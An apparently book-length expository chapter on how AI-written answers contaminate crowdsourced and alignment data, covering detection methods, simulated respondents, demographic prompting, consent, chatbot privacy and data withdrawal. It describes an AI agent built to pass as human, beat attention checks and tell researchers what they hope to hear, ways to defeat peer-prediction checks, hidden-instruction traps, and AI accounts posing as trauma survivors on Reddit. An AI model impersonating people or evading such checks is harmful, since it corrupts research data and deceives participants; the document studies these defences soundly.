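AI help can improve an answer by ordinary standards of quality. In the study of 720 Prolific workers, the summaries the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. But they were more alike, with a homogeneity score of 46% against 27%. A buyer who selects the most complete answers would therefore tend to keep the AI-written ones and lose variety. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, concludes that careful, coherent answers are no longer a reliable sign of good data.

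Model-written answers also differ from human ones in what they express. Zhang and colleagues compared model-written answers with human ones from three studies that predated ChatGPT. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models wrote about the same groups in neutral, abstract terms. A developer who used model-written answers to learn how people insult one another would see less dehumanising language than people actually use.

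In an invented example, 1,000 people explain why they stopped taking an antidepressant. If everyone wrote their own answer, 40% would mention embarrassment. But 300 of them, who are no different from the rest, let a chatbot answer, and it always blames side effects. The share that mentions embarrassment drops to 28%, with an apparent margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The data contain at most 701 viewpoints, and one of those counts 300 times. If the chatbot is treated as one more respondent with a weight of 300, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of

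1,000² / (700 × 1² + 300²) = about 11

Real AI-assisted answers are not identical, so the loss would be smaller than this. But the usual margin of error doesn't include any of it, because it is calculated as if 1,000 people had answered independently.

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, men, Black participants, Republicans, people with a college education and newcomers to Prolific were more likely to report using AI. If one of these groups is underrepresented in a sample and each member is given a weight of 3, any answer a chatbot wrote for them also counts three times. The documentation would show that the group has its proper share of the data, even though a model wrote part of that share. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that models' answers cover a narrow range of values.

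People who write everything themselves may still be influenced by AI. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) call this *spillover* in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. Someone may answer differently because they suspect that the other participant in an experiment is a machine, or pick up phrases from chatbots and use them elsewhere. A detector can't distinguish those borrowed phrases from ordinary changes in language, and it would be odd not to count the text as human writing.

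### Warnings, blocked pasting and other defences

In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting, added two kinds of bot check, and hid an instruction that software could read but people could not see. Only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 16 people (1.6%) followed the hidden instruction. Just 2 of those 16 had a suspicious score on the bot check, so the hidden instruction and the bot check mostly caught different people. A few participants passed every check but gave identical, nonsensical answers.

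| Defence | Evidence that it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | Xu and Malkin found no AI use in a group of 50 on Prolific after such a request | Dishonest workers can ignore it, and in the 2023 study workers who received a direct request wrote summaries with fewer keywords |
| Blocking pasting | Together with a direct request, it cut the classifier's estimate by almost half | It hides evidence. On Mechanical Turk, 29% of answers were then of low quality, and at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI |
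| Timing | Implausibly fast work is a reason to check an answer, whatever the cause | Some honest people are fast, and a person who uses AI can take their time |
| Text detectors | A classifier built for one task can work well | General tools are unreliable, especially on short or partly human answers |
| Attention checks | They catch people who aren't reading | Language models answer most of them correctly |

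Response times can mislead specialists too. In 2026 a group of researchers suggested, based on response-time patterns, that bots may have entered one of their Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they report that they later accepted a critic's argument that the patterns could not establish this.

Even a fairly good detector wrongly flags many human answers when most answers are human. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the human answers. It then flags 90 AI answers and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged answers are human. If people who write in a plain, formal style or in a second language are over-represented among the 45, removing their answers makes the data less representative.

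Most preference judgements are a single click, which leaves no text to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted a method called *peer prediction*, which scores raters by comparing their answers with those of other raters. The buyer has a language model judge the same pairs of replies, then sorts the pairs by the model's verdict. For each set of pairs with the same verdict, a simple version of the score is:

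score = agreement with another rater on the same pair − agreement with that rater's answer on a different pair

Suppose that, in pairs where the model chose reply A, people choose A 60% of the time and two attentive raters agree on the same pair 80% of the time. Their answers on two unrelated pairs match by chance 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so each rater scores the difference, 0.28. A rater who copies the model always answers A. That answer matches the other rater's 60% of the time, whether on the same pair or a different one, so the copier scores zero because the method rewards only agreement that the model's verdict doesn't already explain.

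To test the method, the researchers took a dataset of 10,461 comparisons and replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen genuine rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative methods. The result depends on which model the buyer chooses, because a cheat who uses a different one is harder to detect. In theory, a rater could also defeat the method by working out an honest answer and then blending it with the AI's.

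Like other checks based on agreement, the score may also penalise sincere raters with minority tastes. Some genuine raters in the test scored below the cheats' average, though the researchers mention hard questions and undetected cheating as possible reasons.

Live interviews and small groups of raters whom the buyer knows make cheating harder, but they cost more and give people less privacy. A complete ban on AI would exclude some people who need help to write at all. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when AI use is acceptable, and about half of the 120 who answered named situations where some help would be acceptable, most often to polish the language. A developer could allow such help, ask people to disclose it, and keep their first draft with the polished version. Clear instructions and enough paid time would also remove some of the reasons to hand the work to AI.

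### When nobody is at the keyboard

An AI agent can also complete a whole task alone. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an artificial survey respondent that kept its answers consistent with an invented age, income, education and home state. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It named 95.5% of American state capitals correctly when given a postgraduate's profile, but 30% when given the profile of someone who had not finished high school. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

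Westwood had told the agent to pass as human. When Xu and Malkin tried ordinary browser agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. This default honesty helps against careless users but doesn't stop someone who instructs an agent to lie.

It is unclear whether such agents are already common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey's checks is easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also object that Westwood doesn't distinguish people who get AI help from agents that act alone. One of the five co-authors works for Prolific and another has advised the company.

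Two studies from 2026 give very different estimates:

- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% elsewhere. The answers it flagged looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had a much larger effect on the data.
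- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. In person, 2.4% of real people failed too. If the tests caught every agent, correcting for such false alarms would leave roughly 4% to 40%.

Prolific funded the first study and built its detector, which correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool. The trial used five known agents, so it doesn't show how many agents designed to avoid detection would get through. Prolific credits researchers twice what they paid for any participant the tool flags, but this doesn't compensate them for agents it misses.

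### Asking a model to play a missing group

If models can imitate survey participants this well, a developer might be tempted to use them openly in place of people it failed to recruit. The simplest method is *demographic prompting*, in which the developer tells a model to judge a text as, for example, a Black woman would.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 openly available models. They had 43,402 judgements by 971 people of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, on a five-point scale. They compared the whole spread of a group's answers with the spread that the model predicted:

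similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the answers must move to match) / 4

The average rating alone can be misleading. Suppose half of a group rates a comment "not offensive at all" and the other half rates it "very offensive". A model that predicts the midpoint for everyone gets the average right, but each prediction is two steps away from the person's actual rating, so the similarity is only 0.5.

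Without any profile, all the models were closest to the judgements of White, college-educated people. Adding a profile did not correct this in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. It moved their predictions slightly closer to the answers of White people and men, and further from those of women, Asian people and, above all, Black people. The drop was largest for offensiveness, where similarity to Black women's judgements fell by 0.087, or about a third of a step on the scale.

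The reason appears when the effect of a profile is compared with the real difference between a group and everybody else. These figures are for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | How far its ratings differ from the overall average | How far the profile moved the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian people | −0.003 | +0.010 |
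| White people | −0.018 | −0.026 |

Black participants found the comments somewhat more offensive, but the models exaggerated the difference. Women's ratings were almost identical to everyone's, yet the models portrayed women as more easily offended. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile leads the model to use a stereotype of the group. This fits the earlier finding that demographics barely help to predict a new rater's judgements, since a model given only a demographic label has to guess everything else about the person.

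Profiles also helped models agree with people who had no college education and made agreement worse with people who had graduate degrees, so the results don't fit a simple pattern of majorities gaining and minorities losing. Each text had only about six judgements, so the measured spread within a group often depends on one or two people, though the main comparisons held up when this was checked. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may do better. Within the range tested, larger models agreed better with people in general but gained no more from a profile. Versions that had not yet had instruction training moved closer to every group when given a profile, so the problem may arise in the training that turns a model into an assistant.

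### From a questionnaire to half a million examples

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, gave models real people's answers to work from. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, for which interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, mostly face to face. They chose 20 countries and drew 100 people from each, matched to the country by sex, age and education. Then they turned each person's answers into training examples:

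1. The researchers kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do or value, and dropped those about habits or facts, such as how often someone attends a religious service.
2. A language model received one person's demographic profile and their answers to a group of questions. It invented five situations in which a user might ask for advice, each with a reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't.
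3. A model expanded the short replies into the kind of answer a chatbot gives, without changing the values behind them.

Someone who told the interviewer that family matters far more than work might be the basis for an invented user who must choose between a promotion and caring for an ailing parent. The result is about 500,000 preference examples, all in English.

The researchers trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries and gave each version 900 dilemmas. An AI judge scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much they favoured planning ahead, and the researchers compared these scores with those from an older international study. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), relative to the untrained model. Just telling the model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%. In a separate comparison for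 India, examples built from invented personas cut the error by 7.0% and the same number built from survey answers cut it by 18.1%, so the real answers added something beyond what the model had already learned about the country.

This benchmark is imperfect because the older study surveyed middle managers, not whole populations. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recruited 176 evaluators through Prolific. In India, Brazil and Japan, 104 of them saw pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each, and chose the one more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability that they chose the *PLURAL* model's answer over the untrained model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be chance. The other 72, in India and Brazil, compared the *PLURAL* model with one trained on the human judgements in the Community Alignment dataset. The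 probability of choosing the *PLURAL* model's answer was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil, and the combined figure of 57% did not show a clear preference.

These numbers probably overstate the difference that ordinary users would notice, because the researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. The evaluators were also disproportionately young and male. They judged which answer was typical of their country, not which one they would want, and many Indians may not want a typically Indian answer. After training, the five national models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, or 30% with a different training method.

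Here too, half a million examples based on 2,000 people's questionnaires, about 250 per person, contain no more independent views than the questionnaires did. With 100 people per country, an estimate that half the population holds a certain value has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, however many stories a model writes about those people.

*PLURAL* is still a better way to fill a gap than demographic prompting, because it starts from what people said. It can apply their recorded values to new situations, but it can't supply what the interviewer never asked about. For example, a questionnaire about family, work and religion won't show that patients give up waiting on the phone to their doctor's surgery. A simulated person also can't change their mind, or object that a story based on their answers misses what they meant.

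Developers also can't confirm that a simulation is right about a missing group without data from that group. The researchers had planned to test their models with people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe too, but Prolific had too few participants there. Synthetic data is most tempting in such places and hardest to check. A developer could use simulated answers to guess which questions will divide people, and then recruit members of the group to answer those questions.

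## Who has consented, and to what?

*PLURAL* turned people's survey answers into half a million training examples. The respondents had agreed to an interview about their values and probably did not know that a chatbot might one day learn from their answers. People who write rubrics, chat with an AI or post on forums may likewise have agreed to one use of their words but not another.

*Informed consent* is an agreement that a person gives freely, knowing enough to judge what they are agreeing to. The idea comes from medical research. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for American research, divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and research rules add a right to withdraw. For alignment data, the four parts mean roughly this:

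- **Information:** the person learns who will read and use the material, for what purpose, and what could go wrong.
- **Understanding:** the person has taken this in, which requires more than a link to a policy.
- **Free choice:** the person can refuse without losing something they need.
- **Withdrawal:** the person can change their mind, and knows what a change of mind can still undo.

### Paid workers

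Katya, the former journalist who worked through Mercor, never learned who the client was or what her data was for. Someone in her position might agree to write rubrics for a medical chatbot but refuse to write them for a system that screens benefit claims, and can't make that choice without knowing the purpose. Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, since competitors could work out a model's weaknesses from its list of tasks. But a client could tell workers what kind of system they are helping to build, and whether their text will train it or test it, without revealing its name.

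In university research, an ethics board usually checks what researchers tell participants. Whether crowd workers get this protection in the United States depends on whether they are "human subjects" under a set of federal regulations called the Common Rule. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) explains that this depends mainly on whether the information researchers obtain is about the workers themselves, because the rule defines a human subject as a living person *about* whom a researcher obtains information. A crowd worker who labels nouns and verbs supplies information about grammar, much as a research assistant would. Workers in another study were clearly human subjects, because they each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with the age and gender they reported.

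Preference judgements are harder to classify. A rater who applies the client's rule mostly supplies information about the reply, but one who says which reply they would rather receive also supplies information about themselves. A researcher who compares these preferences by age or religion is studying the raters.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole. One team collects ratings and publishes them without names, but doesn't analyse the raters. Another team downloads the ratings and uses them to analyse the raters. Under some institutions' policies, neither study needs an ethics review, although a single study that did both would need one. The workers do the same tasks and run the same risks in either case.

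Of 703 papers that used crowd workers at leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned an ethics review or an exemption from one. Many of the others might have qualified for an exemption, but researchers at institutions bound by the Common Rule can't grant it to themselves. The rule binds only institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, so a company that pays for ratings out of its own funds may not need a review or an exemption.

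### Labelling disturbing text

A review matters most when the work itself can cause harm. In January 2023, TIME reported on low-paid Kenyan workers at the outsourcing firm Sama who had labelled text for OpenAI. OpenAI needed examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a system to detect them, so the workers read descriptions of child abuse, murder, suicide and torture. All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one said he had recurring visions after reading a passage about sexual abuse. Sama said counselling was available, but workers described it as rare and unhelpful. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early.

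In July 2023, former workers on the project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. Some told the Guardian that nobody had properly warned them how brutal the material would be. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators from the same firm. The diagnoses are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they can't be used to estimate how often labelling text for AI causes the disorder, because the moderators had also reviewed images and videos and the diagnoses formed part of a lawsuit.

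A worker learns very little about the material from a contract that mentions "sensitive content". An employer could show applicants a few mild examples, describe the worst categories in plain words, and let each person exclude some of them. Where jobs are scarce, giving workers a free choice is harder than informing them, because someone who would lose their income by leaving the task isn't free to withdraw. An employer can change this by offering a transfer to other work at the same pay.

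### Project Lily

Chatbot users write to get help, and many don't think of themselves as supplying data. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) described leaked documents about a project in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers check whether a reply answers the question, and look for flattery, condescension and stray emojis. They also mark down replies in which the chatbot pretends to be a person, for example by claiming to know what an experience is like.

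The work has a reasonable purpose, since people who read ordinary conversations might have caught the flattery that OpenAI's standard tests missed in GPT-4o. But in some of those conversations, users treat ChatGPT as a therapist. Tech Times UK reports that users often ask the chatbot to keep a secret.

Reviewers don't see usernames, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. OpenAI says it first removes personal information with a model called Privacy Filter, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

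OpenAI has published a version of this filter, which it describes as "not an anonymization tool". It detects eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a corrected benchmark, it found 98.08% of the identifiers. If it did equally well on real chats and its misses were independent, a conversation with ten identifiers would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.9808¹⁰) of keeping at least one. OpenAI uses a specially trained version internally, which may do better. On one specialised kind of text, further training raised the filter's F1 score from 54% to 96%, so its performance can vary widely with the material.

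Even a filter that never missed an identifier would leave many people recognisable. Suppose a user writes, "I'm the only midwife on the island, and I stopped my antidepressants after the inquest." The sentence contains none of the eight kinds of text, but any of the user's neighbours would know who wrote it. In 2024, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues studied real conversations that users had agreed to share, and found that software that detects identifiers is not enough to protect people who discuss matters such as their sexual preferences or drug use.

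Before publication, Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that the company didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after publication. There, OpenAI states that authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review. OpenAI was already using this wording about human access by June 2026, so it did not add the disclosure in response to the report.

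The information was therefore available, but probably few users knew about it. Somebody who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. This is only one person's impression, but older research on privacy policies makes it believable. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that people rarely read such policies and often misunderstand them. A user would have had to consult at least six documents to find out how OpenAI used chats in May 2025.

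Users can refuse to let OpenAI train on their conversations. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and people who turn it off keep their chat history. But if a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Someone who objects to one careless sentence about antidepressants could give OpenAI everything they wrote before it. OpenAI may also use material from certain cybersecurity sessions whatever the setting.

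### The lawsuits and the European duty to inform

Soon after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled users about their privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Another proposed class action, filed in October, accuses OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training models on it, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a parent or guardian may manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account, but this protects only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's or guardian's.

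OpenAI's position in an earlier, separate case suggests how it might respond. A user had accused the company of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI argued that she had "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which mention disclosure to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A court may accept this as legal consent, but informed consent requires more, because people can be bound by terms they never understood.

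In the European Union, companies must tell people what happens to their data even when they don't rely on consent to use it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case somewhat similar to Project Lily. An EU agency had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, then passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, and doesn't depend on whether the recipient can identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had this duty from the moment it collected each conversation, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote it.

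This is a strong argument that removing usernames is no substitute for telling people. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The case concerned the data rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble the GDPR, and the judges did not consider whether a help page gives chatbot users adequate notice.

### What other companies do by default

King and colleagues compared the privacy policies of six American developers as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Most let users opt out, but some did not. Some developers kept chats indefinitely. Reporting and company documents from 2026 cover the three largest specialist chatbots.

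| Service | If the user leaves the settings alone |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI may train on chats and let contractors read them |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | OpenAI doesn't train on chats |
| Claude, personal accounts | Anthropic says human review covers users who have switched the setting on |
| Gemini | Google tells users that people review some saved chats |
| Amazon's Nova, Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot | As of May 2025, the companies appeared to train on chats |

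The number of Claude users with the training setting on is a poor measure of how many made a considered choice. When Anthropic introduced the choice in August 2025, existing users saw a notice with a prominent "Accept" button and a training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked the button without noticing the switch had agreed to training.

OpenAI's treatment of businesses weakens the argument that a chatbot can't improve unless training on users' data is the default. OpenAI doesn't train on organisations' data unless they explicitly opt in. Plus and Pro subscribers pay but get the same default as free users, which counts against the reply that individuals provide their data in return for a cheap service.

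### Public posts and people in crisis

Someone who posts on a public forum has agreed to let strangers read the post, but doesn't necessarily expect a company to train on it. In a 2018 study by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, few Twitter users knew that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. American privacy law mostly doesn't require asking. King and colleagues point out that even California's relatively strict privacy law excludes most publicly available information. The GDPR does cover it, but lets companies rely on grounds other than consent.

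The conflict is sharper when people write because they urgently need help. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit, offers support by text message, including to people who are considering suicide. In January 2022 Politico revealed that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had founded and partly owned, which made software for customer service staff. Crisis Text Line defended the arrangement by saying that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms of service, which ran to about 50 paragraphs. After several days of criticism, it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

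Although there was no public evidence that anybody had used the data to identify a texter, the consent was poor. A person in a suicidal crisis can't be expected to study 50 paragraphs, and refusing them would have meant going without the service. The new purpose was also far from the original one. Under the data protection principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation should use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. A texter might well accept the charity studying old conversations to recognise urgent messages sooner, but object to the same conversations being used to improve a shop's complaints department.

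In a 2025 case, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure how persuasive AI is by using AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier public posts. In their instructions to the model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The researchers argued that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently. That is probably right, but they could have recruited volunteers who agreed to join discussions where some participants might be AI. After the forum's moderators protested, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

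### People in someone else's story

The invented patient who stopped taking an antidepressant mentioned a sister who had seen the box and made a joke. The patient can consent to the use of their own story but not on behalf of the sister, who may not know the story exists. Posts on r/AmItheAsshole are largely about such people, since every conflict involves another party. A chatbot user may also paste in a friend's messages and ask what they mean.

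Asking everyone mentioned in a personal account for consent would often be impossible, and sometimes dangerous. A person who describes a violent partner shouldn't need that partner's permission. The GDPR requires organisations to inform people whose data they got from someone else, but makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. When a developer can't get consent, it can still limit what it keeps. In a test about embarrassment, for example, "a relative made a joke" works as well as quoting the writer's sister. If the account also mentions the sister's diagnosis or workplace, the developer should delete those details before a rater or a model reads the text.

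### When the data concern a community

Individual consent can also fail to protect a group's interests. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood samples from members of the Havasupai, a Native American people, who believed the samples were for research on diabetes. Other researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's account of their origins, so it affected members who had never given blood. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

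The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles in 2019 to address such claims:

- **Collective benefit:** the community gains from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control:** the community decides who may use the data and how.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data have to show how their work supports the community.
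- **Ethics:** the community's own view of benefits and harms guides decisions throughout the life of the data.

CARE was a response to an emphasis in science on making data easy to find and reuse. An openly licensed collection of stories in an Indigenous language may suit a developer well but give the language's speakers no say in what a chatbot does with the stories.

The main difficulty is deciding who speaks for the community. An elected council, a group of elders and younger speakers in a distant city may disagree. The claim is even harder to apply to groups without institutions, such as people who have taken antidepressants. A patients' organisation can advise on how to use its members' accounts, but it has no obvious authority to consent for every patient. Community approval is therefore best treated as an additional requirement, and individual members should still be able to refuse.

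### Why withdrawal is hard

A developer can delete a file in seconds, but a model trained on it doesn't contain the file in any one place. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and each step depends on the results of the earlier ones.

A toy model with a single weight shows why a withdrawn example's effect can't simply be subtracted from a trained model. The weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. The first example has a value of 8 and moves the weight to 4. The second has a value of 4, so the weight stays there. If the person who wrote the first example then withdraws consent, subtracting the 4 it added gives 0, but a model trained only on the second example would have a weight of 2. The results differ because the second step depended on the first. In a large language model, later steps also depend on earlier ones, across billions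 of weights and a vast number of steps.

The reliable way to remove withdrawn material from a model is to retrain the model without it. Developers can reduce the retraining needed by dividing the data into sections and training a separate model on each, so that a withdrawal affects only one model, but each model then learns from only part of the data. Other methods, known as *machine unlearning*, adjust the finished model until it no longer appears to retain the material, but it's difficult to prove that none of it remains.

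Alignment data often influences several models in turn. A preference judgement may shape a reward model, then a language model, and then the training material that the language model generates for the next model. OpenAI states that it may use information together with its models to generate synthetic prompts and other training material. Removing the influence of a withdrawn conversation would therefore require changes to all of the models and generated material it had affected.

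The companies promise less than the word "withdrawal" suggests. OpenAI promises not to train on *new* conversations once a user opts out. It deletes cleared chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Separating a chat from the account protects the user's privacy, but it also removes the means of finding the chat when the user wants it deleted.

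Regulators can order more drastic action. King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission made three companies delete algorithms as well as the personal data used to train them, although none was a large language model developer. Such an order is a punishment for unlawful collection, and nobody could apply it each time one person changes their mind. It would be more practical to give contributors a deadline for removing everything, and to promise that later requests will apply to the stored copy and all future training runs.

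### How raters can be identified

The rater-level data and demographics that outsiders need for checking whom a dataset represents can also reveal who the raters are.

Suppose a developer publishes the separate answers of 1,000 UK raters who judged replies about antidepressants. It has replaced their names with numbers. One rater, number 417, once told a colleague that she had taken part. The colleague knows a few ordinary facts about her and filters the file:

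| What the colleague filters by | Raters who still match |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| Woman | 510 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 70 |
| Lives in Wales | 4 |
| Indian background | 1 |

The colleague can now read every judgement that participant 417 made, and the reason she wrote for one of them: "I stopped mine last spring and didn't tell anyone."

Knowing that she had taken part made it much easier for the colleague to identify her row. If 1,000 women in Wales fit the description, a stranger who found the same row would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which of them wrote it. Developers should recruit more people from rare groups to make their data representative, but this makes the problem worse because they then publish more rows that match only one person.

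One common protection is *k-anonymity*, which requires every published combination of characteristics to fit at least *k* people. If the developer drops the region and six women then match her row, *k* for that row is 6. But without the region, nobody can check whether the raters from Wales answered differently or weight them correctly. K-anonymity can also fail to hide sensitive information. If the developer had recruited only people who had stopped taking an antidepressant, the colleague would learn that she had stopped just by knowing she was in the dataset, whichever row was hers.

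The answers can identify people even without demographics. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed this was possible with film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Eight of a subscriber's ratings with approximate dates, even if two were wrong, were enough to single out 99% of the records. To identify a person this way, someone would need to know those ratings from another source, which is less likely for preferences between AI answers than for films that people review in public.

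A developer can reduce the risk by publishing separate files for different purposes. One could hold demographics and multiple-choice ratings, and another could hold the written reasons, with nothing linking them. Researchers who need both could work with the full data under supervision. Raters should hear about these arrangements before they start, since someone may be willing to share a rating publicly but a written reason only with the research team.

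### Broad consent and its alternatives

*Broad consent* is permission for a range of future uses that nobody can yet list in full. Medical researchers rely on it for collections of tissue and health records, and the Common Rule has allowed it under certain conditions since 2018. AI companies can make a similar case. A developer can't know in advance which conversation will reveal the next fault in a model, and people asked to approve every possible use soon click without reading. OpenAI argues that training on users' content makes its models more accurate and safer.

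The best argument for leaving the setting on by default is that requiring an explicit opt-in could leave the developer with the least data on conversations where a bad reply could do the most harm. Suppose that 10% of conversations concern mental health. If users opt in for 5% of these and 20% of other conversations, the share of the data about mental health falls from 10% to 2.7% (0.5/18.5).

But this gap arises because people are especially unwilling to share such conversations, and a default they haven't noticed doesn't change their minds. Medical collections also usually combine broad consent with independent oversight and a clear statement of who may use the material. A company that wants similar freedom could let an outside board approve new uses and publish what it approved.

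**Specific opt-in** means asking for permission when the person can see what they would be sharing. After a conversation about antidepressants, the chatbot could ask, "May a trained reviewer read this conversation to improve our answers about medication?", show the text with proposed deletions, and treat silence as a refusal. If few people agree, the developer could recruit and pay people with relevant experience, as it already does for other kinds of data. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, gave people free access to ChatGPT after they agreed to share their transcripts. They agreed explicitly, but those who couldn't afford the paid version were less free to refuse.

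**Paid licences** can define the use and its duration, but the money doesn't always reach the writers. Reddit's agreement to license its content to Google was reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and the users who wrote the posts received no share. In 2024, by contrast, the publisher HarperCollins let some non-fiction writers choose whether to accept $2,500 for a three-year licence to train AI on their book. The three-year term limits further training, but a model already trained on the book will still have learned from it after the licence ends.

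**Community control** lets an organisation that answers to the people concerned decide how their data is used. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading sentences. Over ten days in 2018, about 2,500 people contributed some 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and has refused to hand them over to large technology companies. Under its licence, Te Hiku is a guardian of the data, and any use must benefit Māori. This approach depends on an institution that people already trust, and building one takes far longer than building a dataset.
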